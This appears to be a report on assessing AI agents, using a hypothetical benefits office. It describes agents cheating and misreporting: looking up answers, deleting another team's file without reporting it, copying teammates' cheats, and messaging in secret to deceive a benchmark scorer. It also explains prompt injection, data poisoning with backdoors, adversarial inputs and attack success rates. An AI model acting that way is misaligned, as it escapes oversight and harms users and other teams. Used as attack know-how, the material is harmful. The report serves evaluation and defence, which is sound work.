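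To tell the two apart, testers run each task several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. With eight attempts, the first agent's pass@k is almost 100% and its pass^k is 43%. For the second agent, both are 90%. Pass@k is a fair measure for a programmer who can ask for eight drafts and keep one that works. The benefits office normally acts on one attempt per claim, so it would not get the benefit of choosing among several attempts, which a supplier's pass@k figure includes.

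### Four measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide the reliability of agents into four dimensions, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. They use "reliability" more broadly than safety engineers usually do, to include robustness and the severity of failures. The table gives the main formula for each dimension. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

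| Dimension | Main formula | Question at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed | Does the same claim get the same result twice? |
| Robustness | Accuracy with a disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 | Does a search that times out lead to more mistakes? |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure | Is the agent less confident about the claims it gets wrong? |
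| Safety | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? |

Consistency also includes whether the agent takes similar steps each time and whether its costs vary. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from the average because good scores on the other dimensions could hide a rare disaster.

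However, their safety score is itself an average, in which each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a violation of severity 1 in one task out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a violation of severity 0.25 in four. The benefits office would want to see the rates of severe and minor violations separately, since one agent might be exposing claimants' medical records and the other omitting a reference number.

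A high predictability score can also mislead. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in every claim and gets 90% of them right. It scores 0.91, but its confidence doesn't help decide which claims a clerk should check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report the AUROC, which here is the chance that the agent was more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed.

The two sets of tasks, or benchmarks, were GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and changed the format of the data. They also injected faults into tools and logins with a probability of 20%. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing, and a language model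 checked the records for broken rules.

Most agents handled the faults and the new formats well. Surprisingly, rewording the instructions without changing the task caused some of them more trouble. This matters for the benefits office because claimants describe the same circumstances in many different ways. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run, but in a different order. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

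The project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists agents with accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranks third for reliability. Its confidence was barely better than chance at separating its successes from its failures, with an AUROC of 0.54. The highest AUROC of any agent is 0.75. If an office used the most accurate agent to process claims and had a clerk check only the low-confidence ones, many of the agent's mistakes would be missed. Between 1% and 33% of tasks involved a violation, depending on the agent.

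The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency score of 0.80, higher than most of the others, because failing every time counts as consistent. Consistency scores are therefore useful only alongside accuracy. Running each task only five times also inflates the score. An agent with an even chance of success at every task should score 0, but with five runs it would average 0.2, because on some tasks it would get the same result four or five times by chance.

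Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. Their data broadly support this, but part of the contrast comes from the scales. Robustness scores were already between 0.84 and 0.99, so the overall average had little room to rise. The newest models on the tracker in late November 2026 were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four have successors, so the scores may understate what current agents can do.

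The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because the other 24 contained errors. An agent that broke no rules in those 26 could still break them in up to 11% of similar tasks, by the same calculation as for the storms. Running each task five times does little to reduce this uncertainty, because it adds no new tasks. The researchers also used one software set-up for each benchmark, relied on an AI judge that can make mistakes, and did not test the agents against deliberate attacks.

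Their experience shows how easily a measurement can go wrong. An early version of the consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs were not unanimous. Because the formula was public, four readers were able to spot the error independently. The team also found that its GAIA agents could look up the answers. Some answers were in a file in a folder that the agents could open, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that had a copy. The team blocked access to both before producing its final results. A benefits office that tests an agent on old claims should check that the agent cannot look up how the clerks decided them.

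### How often agents cheat

An agent that looks up the answers is reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. A success rate can hide this, because the cheating runs count as successes. At the benefits office, an agent told to clear a backlog might mark claims as screened without opening the documents, which would make it look very fast.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free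 up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

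The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be chance, but the differences between neighbours may be chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average can also hide differences between scenarios, as described above. A rate of 4% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario out of 25. An operator whose work resembles that scenario should expect a rate near 100%, so the results for each scenario matter more than the ranking. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes.

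AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Any count depends on testers noticing the cheating, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that they usually rely on people or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The benefits office could similarly add test claims in which an attached payslip contradicts the form. An agent that approved such a claim either did not read the payslip or ignored it.

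A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may not hold when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

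Agents can also communicate when testers believe they are separate. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive a cybersecurity benchmark's scorer, according to Faisal. Counting them as 1,200 independent trials would have greatly overstated the evidence. If the benefits office plans to let its agents share notes, it should test them that way and count each connected group as one trial.

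## Assessing deliberate attacks

A low failure rate in ordinary use is poor evidence that a system will withstand a deliberate attack. Reliability figures average over the inputs a system usually receives, whereas an attacker searches for an input that makes it fail and then reuses it. If one document in a million has an odd feature that makes the benefits agent approve an invalid claim, the office might go for years without receiving one by chance. A fraudster who discovers that feature can submit such a document every week and sell copies to others.

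Repetition also helps an attacker whose individual attempts usually fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one who repeats a hopeless approach will do worse.

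An inconsistent agent is easier to exploit by repetition, even if nobody tampers with it. If the benefits agent misses 10% of invalid claims at random, a fraudster can resubmit the same claim and have a 52% chance of getting it through within seven tries. If the agent always misses the same kinds of claim, the fraudster first has to find out which. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that approves three out of five identical refund requests. The researchers class this as a security vulnerability because the agent does not enforce the airline's policy consistently.

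### Threat modelling at the benefits office

Threat modelling is the security counterpart of hazard analysis. The assessor works out what is worth protecting, who might attack it, where untrusted input enters the system, what the AI agent could then do, and how far the damage would spread.

The benefits office has to protect its money, the medical records and bank details in its files, the payments that claimants depend on, and the logs, which are the only record of what the agent did. Possible attackers include claimants with invalid claims, organised fraudsters, data thieves, dishonest staff and people with a grudge against a claimant. Everything that outsiders write is untrusted, even after it has reached an internal system. For example, a clerk's case note is untrusted if the clerk pasted a claimant's email into it.

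The assessor then traces each route from a way in to a harmful action.

| Way in | Possible attacker | What the agent might do | How far the damage could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payslip containing hidden instructions | A claimant with an invalid claim | Pass the claim | One claim, or many if the wording circulates |
| A letter containing hidden instructions | A data thief | Open other claimants' files and send out their contents | Every file the agent's account can open |
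| A false tip-off | Someone with a grudge | Suspend a valid claimant's payment | One household |
| Past decisions used for retraining | A dishonest clerk | Learn to pass one kind of invalid claim | Every later claim of that kind |
| An update to the language model | Someone who has broken into the supplier | Anything its account permits | All 200,000 claims |

The last column depends mainly on how the office has set up the agent. If the agent starts each claim with an empty memory and can open only that claimant's file, a malicious letter affects one claim. If the agent keeps notes between claims, or its account can open every file, the same letter could affect every claim.

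*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, illustrates this with an imagined purchasing agent. To save trouble, a company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of that access, and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account carried out every action. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a system with many to act for them. An assessor who had looked only at the minor tool would have rated it a low risk.

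As in hazard analysis, each attack route should lead to a requirement that a tester can check, such as "No document in one claimant's file can cause the agent to open another claimant's file". A single counterexample would show that the system fails this requirement.

### How the main attacks work

An attacker can manipulate a system's inputs while it is running. A learned model often combines thousands of numbers into a score, and an attacker can make tiny changes that all push the score the same way. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the model multiplies each pixel's brightness by either 1 or −1 before adding them up. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel's brightness by 0.01 moves the score by about 1, because most of the changes cancel out. If the attacker instead matches the direction of each change to the pixel's multiplier, the score moves by 100. Real models are more complicated,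 but this is roughly why changes too small for a person to notice can cause errors in a model that handles random noise well.

The altered input can be a physical object. A printed pattern on a sign or jacket can make a camera system misread the scene, although the pattern has to work from different distances and in changing light. Attackers can also falsify a sensor's signal, which requires no weakness in the model. At the water works, an intruder who freezes the chlorine reading causes the same overdose as a faulty sensor, but can also choose a night when few staff are on duty and falsify the alarm's reading.

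An attacker poisons a model by altering the data it learns from. Suppose a dishonest clerk wrongly passes 20 claims that share an unusual feature, and the office trains its next agent on 200,000 past decisions that include them. If the agent learns to pass any claim with that feature, it has a backdoor. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen claims would have about a 10% chance of including any such claim, so the agent's measured accuracy would hardly change. Reviewers therefore need to know where the training data came from and who could have altered it, as well as how the model scored.

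Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the claimant's letter as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, but training does not guarantee that they will. A sentence that presents a harmful step as part of the office's normal procedure may closely resemble legitimate sentences, which makes it hard for a filter to catch without also blocking legitimate letters.

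An attacker can also compromise a supplier, a model or a tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers publish malicious tools with names similar to those of legitimate ones, and that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A tool can also send instructions to the agent in its reply. The agencies describe a support agent that checks permissions only when it starts up, so it keeps relying on the old approval after an attacker takes over one of its components.

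### Checklists and their gaps

Assessors can compare their threat model with published lists of attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques used against AI systems. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. For each entry, the assessor records how the attack could reach the system, or why it could not. At the benefits office, the entry on poisoning might prompt someone to ask who can edit old decisions. CISA and its partners advise industrial operators to use ATLAS alongside ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, because an intruder may need only a stolen password.

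The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners judged in May 2026 that ATLAS and a similar list from OWASP, a software security foundation, concentrate on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks that are possible only against agents. Assessors also cannot tell from a general list what an attack would lead to at a particular site. The same prompt injection could produce a rude letter at one office and a data breach at another. The Princeton researchers point out that security frameworks deal with attackers and do not fully cover the damage an unreliable agent can do without being attacked.

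STPA-Sec, the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the harm instead. The analyst takes each unsafe control action and asks how somebody could cause it on purpose. At the water works, one such action is the controller raising the chlorine dose when the water already has enough. A dirty sensor could cause this by accident, and an intruder could cause it by falsifying the reading. A second sensor might protect against both, but only if the intruder cannot reach it. Two sensors on the same network may wear out independently, but a single break-in could still falsify both readings.

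Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, tried the method in a wargame at Carnegie Mellon University. The imagined system was a swarm of drones guarding the edge of a military base, with an AI agent passing orders from a single human operator. One team used STPA-Sec to choose defences, while the other used a modified version to plan attacks without full knowledge of the design. Both teams listed the same four losses, but the attackers put leaked information first and the defenders put it last.

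The attackers proposed 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and ten were at least partly successful. Disguising intruders as friendly troops failed because the drones identified friendly troops by machine-readable tags. Luring a drone away with ambiguous signals succeeded because the drone was designed to investigate anything unclear. The attackers did not need to fool the drone's model, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem.

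Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, but their exercise had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether a checklist would have done worse. The exercise is better evidence for having a separate team plan the attacks, because the defenders missed about half of them despite using a systematic method. The defenders also overlooked one hazard completely, a drone that nobody can control. Some questions require physical tests, including whether printed patterns could hide intruders from the drones' cameras.

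### How often prompt injection succeeds

The largest public measurement comes from a competition run by Gray Swan with support from AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models acting as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a web page. An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent checking a user's email to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

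Every model failed against some attacks, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded overall. The attack success rate was 4.8% for agents using tools, 3.1% for those operating a screen and 2.5% for those writing code. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, but attackers still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Results from individual developers show how much the setting matters. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 when operating a graphical interface and when working in a constrained coding environment. Digital Applied (2026) gives Anthropic's June figures for adaptive attacks on two later models writing code.

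| System tested | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all settings | About 19,600 in total | 8.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, all settings | About 12,000 in total | 0.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
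| The same, with added safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

The competition's figures are shares of all attempts, whereas 78.6% is the chance that an attacker has succeeded by the 200th attempt. A reviewer who sees 0.41% should check which kind of figure it is. If it were the chance of success per attempt, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

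The figures for Opus 4.6 also depart from the independence formula. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success, but the attackers needed up to 200 to reach that rate. Some tasks were probably much harder to attack than others, so the attackers soon succeeded on the easy ones and further attempts added little. The 0% in constrained coding is encouraging, but by the rule of three, 200 failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, and that limit applies only to attackers like those in the test.

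Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were to such attacks, because competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make it take. A claimant writing to the benefits office would have neither advantage. But competitors could not adapt an attack over several exchanges, as a claimant might over several letters.

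The published rates also exclude attacks that caused the harmful action but left a trace in the agent's reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining conditions, including concealment, in about 53% of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. For an agent that suspends payments without anyone reading its reply first, 16% is the more relevant figure.

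Attacks that work on one model often work on others. When Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their sample that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and reran them on other models, 44% to 81% of them succeeded, depending on the model. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A second language model may therefore be vulnerable to the same attack as the model it is checking.

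Developers have made progress since the competition. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A model that has become better at ignoring hidden instructions could therefore still be more likely to accept a letter claiming, without proof, that a manager has approved a payment.

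### What makes a security test credible

Many developers test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. These tests take little effort to run and repeat, and they can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But the developers often had the same or similar attacks in mind when they built the defence, so passing the test is weak evidence that it will stop a real attacker, who will change the attack in response to the defence.

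*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting round a model's restrictions. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One model trained to resist prompt injection had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but it let through 96% of the adapted ones. Of the four filters tested that screen text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71%.

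The testers had advantages that many criminals lack, including large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, the filter's own confidence scores. The results therefore do not predict how often these defences would fail in practice, and Nasr and colleagues say that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. But keeping a defence secret gave limited protection. When a defence relied on a hidden check, the attack succeeded 76% of the time if the testers did not know the design and 95% if they did.

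A credible test therefore gives skilled people a description of the defences and time to work around them. Automated attacks are not yet an adequate substitute. Nasr and colleagues found that, on a subset of the tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. The report on a test should state how many attempts the testers made, what they knew and when they stopped, because finding no successful attacks is weak evidence of security if the testers tried for only an afternoon.

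Testers should also attack the whole system. At the benefits office, this includes the software that scans letters, the agent's memory, its tools, its account and the clerks who act on its flags. Even a model that resists every malicious letter will not help if an attacker can alter the tax records it consults. An injected instruction to change someone's bank details does no harm if the agent's account cannot change them, even when the model follows the instruction. Walsh and colleagues cite earlier research that criticised tests of generative AI for focusing on the model and paying too little attention to real-world harm.

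For the same reason, testers should count harmful actions instead of judging how the agent's replies sound. An agent may carry out a suspicious instruction and then write that it ignored it. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, a program checked which actions the agent had taken. The benefits office could run such a test with invented claimants in a copy of its system, then look for changed payments, opened files and messages sent outside the office. The copy must be isolated from real accounts.

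Even a good test shows only that particular people failed to break a particular version of a system in the time they had, which does not prove that the system is secure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that current tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. An office that changes its model, tools or permissions should therefore repeat the attacks and give the testers time to devise new ones.

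### Resisting prompt injection or limiting its effects

Developers can train models to resist injected instructions, and operators can design systems in which a successful injection achieves little. Resistance is convenient because it protects every task without removing any of the agent's abilities. In the competition, resistance differed 17-fold between the best and worst models. Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant link between resistance and general ability, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable model is harder to attack.

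Resistance only lowers the success rate of attacks, and one success may be enough. Suppose one claim in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, so that the benefits office faces 200 attempts a year. At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, about one attempt would succeed each year, and at the highest, 8.5%, about 17 would. If the agent's account can open every file, the single success against the more resistant model could expose 200,000 people. If the agent can open only the file it is working on, the 17 successes against the less resistant model would affect 17 claims.

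One way to achieve this is to restrict the agent's permissions. Another is to separate reading from acting. One model reads the claimant's letter but has no tools, and it can return only fixed types of item, such as a date, an amount, or a yes or no. Ordinary software checks those items and passes them to the part of the system that acts, which never receives the letter. An instruction in the letter to email someone's medical records therefore cannot reach the tool that sends email.

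Under this design, an injection can still make the first model report a false income, so the office has to check the figure against tax records. Letters that do not fit the fixed items have to go to a clerk, and these often come from people in unusual circumstances. The more tasks the agent handles without a clerk, the harder it is to keep untrusted text from influencing its actions.

On the present evidence, operators should rely on system design to prevent serious or irreversible harm, and on the model's resistance to attacks only to reduce smaller incidents. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted material from controlling them. Resistance matters more where such limits are impractical, such as when an agent operating a computer for someone may need to read unfamiliar pages and act on what it finds there.

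The water works can use a physical version of the same approach. CISA and its partners recommend that plants send data out to an AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. This suits a model that predicts when a pump will need repair, but a controller that sets the chlorine dose has to send commands to the pump, so the operator would need to run it inside the plant's own network. The agencies also warn that a central store of plant data can help an attacker plan a more precise attack, so the records used to train the controller need protection.

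Government advice on agents is stricter than much current practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend threat modelling and STPA-Sec, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. In follow-up advice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, access to tools and operational privileges. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents in which an agent goes rogue.

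The benefits agent would not meet the Australian Signals Directorate's standard, because it reads sensitive files and can stop someone's income. The office could come closer to meeting it by letting the agent sort claims while a clerk makes every suspension. A hidden instruction could then no longer stop a payment directly, but it could still keep the agent from flagging an invalid claim. A clerk could catch that claim only if the office also checked a random sample of the claims the agent had passed.

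## Assessing automated decisions about people

Even if nobody attacks the benefits agent, only 1,800 of its 11,700 flags a year, or about 15%, will be right. This share is the agent's precision. It depends on the base rate b (the share of claims that are invalid), the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) = 15%

Valid claims outnumber invalid ones by 99 to one, so the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. With a false-positive rate of 5%, even an agent that caught every invalid claim would have a precision of only 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would leave 1,980 valid claims flagged and raise precision to about 48%. For 90% of its flags to be correct, the agent could flag only 200 valid claims a year, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

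Developers often test on data with a much higher proportion of invalid claims than the office receives. If half the test claims were invalid, the same agent would have a precision of 95%. A reviewer should therefore ask for the base rate in the test and recalculate precision for the office's own claims.

### What follows a flag

The harm from a false flag depends on what the office does next. Suppose a clerk reviews each flagged claim before any suspension and wrongly upholds one in 20 flags on valid claims.

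| What follows a flag | Valid claims suspended, 5% false-positive rate | Valid claims suspended, 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension | 9,900 | 1,980 |
| Review by a clerk first | 495 | 99 |

Having clerks review the existing agent's flags would prevent more wrongful suspensions than making the agent five times less likely to flag a valid claim. At half an hour per flag, the reviews would take 5,850 hours a year, enough work for between three and four full-time clerks. The estimated reduction in suspensions assumes that clerks judge each claim for themselves. If they accept the agent's flags without doing so, most of the 9,900 wrongful suspensions will still occur.

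A review can also do harm. Someone applying for the first time has no income while the claim is under review, so a month's delay affects them much as a month's suspension would. The office should therefore record both how many people with valid claims the agent flags and how many weeks they go without money.

### Three benefit systems that failed

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked for evidence that the reported income was correct. People who could not provide it received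 a demand for repayment.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, their income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would infer A$1,000 of unreported earnings in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The calculation is accurate only for people with steady incomes, which many people who claim benefits do not have.

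According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Australian law journal LSJ reports that officials had expected the Robodebt scheme to collect more than A$1 billion. The scheme has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

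In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that the proposed averaging did not comply with the law. The March 2015 proposal to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Tribunal members then questioned the method in a series of cases, and one ruling on 8 March 2017 explicitly found it unlawful. The Canberra Times reports that the Department of Human Services rejected the tribunal's reasoning but did not appeal, which kept the rulings out of public view.

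In April 2017, an outside investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman made matters worse by concluding that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the government resumed it after a pause. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The scheme continued until shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised against aspects of the averaging in September 2019.

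Michigan's unemployment agency launched a $47 million system called MiDAS in late 2013. Its designers meant it to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). By mid-2015, it had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that the system was wrong in 93% of those it reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Estimates of how many people the system wrongly accused range from at least 20,000 (Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*) to about 40,000 (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024).

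One cause was a fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. It also approved and paid claims, then reversed the approvals and demanded the money back. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. People who appeal are not a random sample, but any agency should stop and check when so few findings survive appeal. MiDAS made findings without active human oversight for nearly two years.

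The Dutch tax administration used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found that the model had used applicants' nationality as an indicator of risk, and ruled this discriminatory. Over six years, the administration wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

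Officials also investigated whole groups of families who used the same childcare agency, so the model did not select all of these parents. Much of the harm came after parents were selected for investigation. Under a strict reading of the law, a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit. In 2017, an internal legal adviser and then the national ombudsman recommended compensation for one group of parents, who waited until late 2019 to receive it.

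Of the three systems, only the Dutch one used machine learning. Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and MiDAS appears to have applied fixed rules to matched records. The lessons also apply to learned systems, which can make a false inference about thousands of people, work from incomplete records, and leave those people to prove the error. Machine learning also makes a bad rule harder to find. Anyone who read a description of Robodebt's method could see the problem with averaging. If the benefits agent learned from old decisions in which clerks had averaged people's income, nothing in its code would show this. A tester could detect the averaging by submitting pairs of claims with the same annual income, one earned evenly over the year and the other in a few months.

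### Unequal error rates between groups

An overall error rate can hide that one group bears most of the errors, so testers calculate error rates separately for groups such as men and women, or people of different nationalities. They also have to decide which error rates should be equal across groups, because it may be impossible to equalise all of them.

Suppose groups A and B each submit 10,000 claims, and 100 of group A's claims and 200 of group B's are invalid. The table shows three ways the agent could treat group B.

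| | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Group B, same detection and false-positive rates | 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Group B, same detection rate and precision | 90% | 10.1% | 180 | 990 | 15% |
| Group B, same false-positive rate and precision | 44.5% | 5% | 89 | 490 | 15% |

If the agent makes errors at the same rates in both groups, a flag on someone in group B is more likely to be right. To equalize precision (the share of flags that are right) while still catching 90% of invalid claims, the agent would have to flag valid claimants in group B twice as often. Precision and false-positive rates can both be equal, but only if the agent catches fewer than half of group B's invalid claims. When base rates differ, a system cannot match all three rates across groups unless it makes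 no errors of one kind.

The office has to choose between the false-positive rate and precision, and the consequences of a flag are a good guide. If a flag stops someone's income, the false-positive rate probably matters most, because it is the chance that someone with a valid claim will lose their payment. Precision matters more to the investigators, who need to know how far to trust a flag. As with its other limits, the office should make this choice before seeing the results.

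Calculating these rates requires knowing which claims were really invalid. If clerks have investigated one group more closely, they will have found more of its errors, and its base rate will look higher than it is. Checking a random sample from each group avoids this problem, although small groups may need a much larger sample.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam assessed Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, before relying on it. When the city began designing the model in 2019, caseworkers were selecting the applications, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators could ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

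Smart Check had extensive safeguards. Its scores came from a type of model that lets people trace each score back to individual inputs. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits, and excluded gender, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city also completed assessments of data protection and human rights.

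Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the first version's results, using figures the city calculated for it.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
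| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

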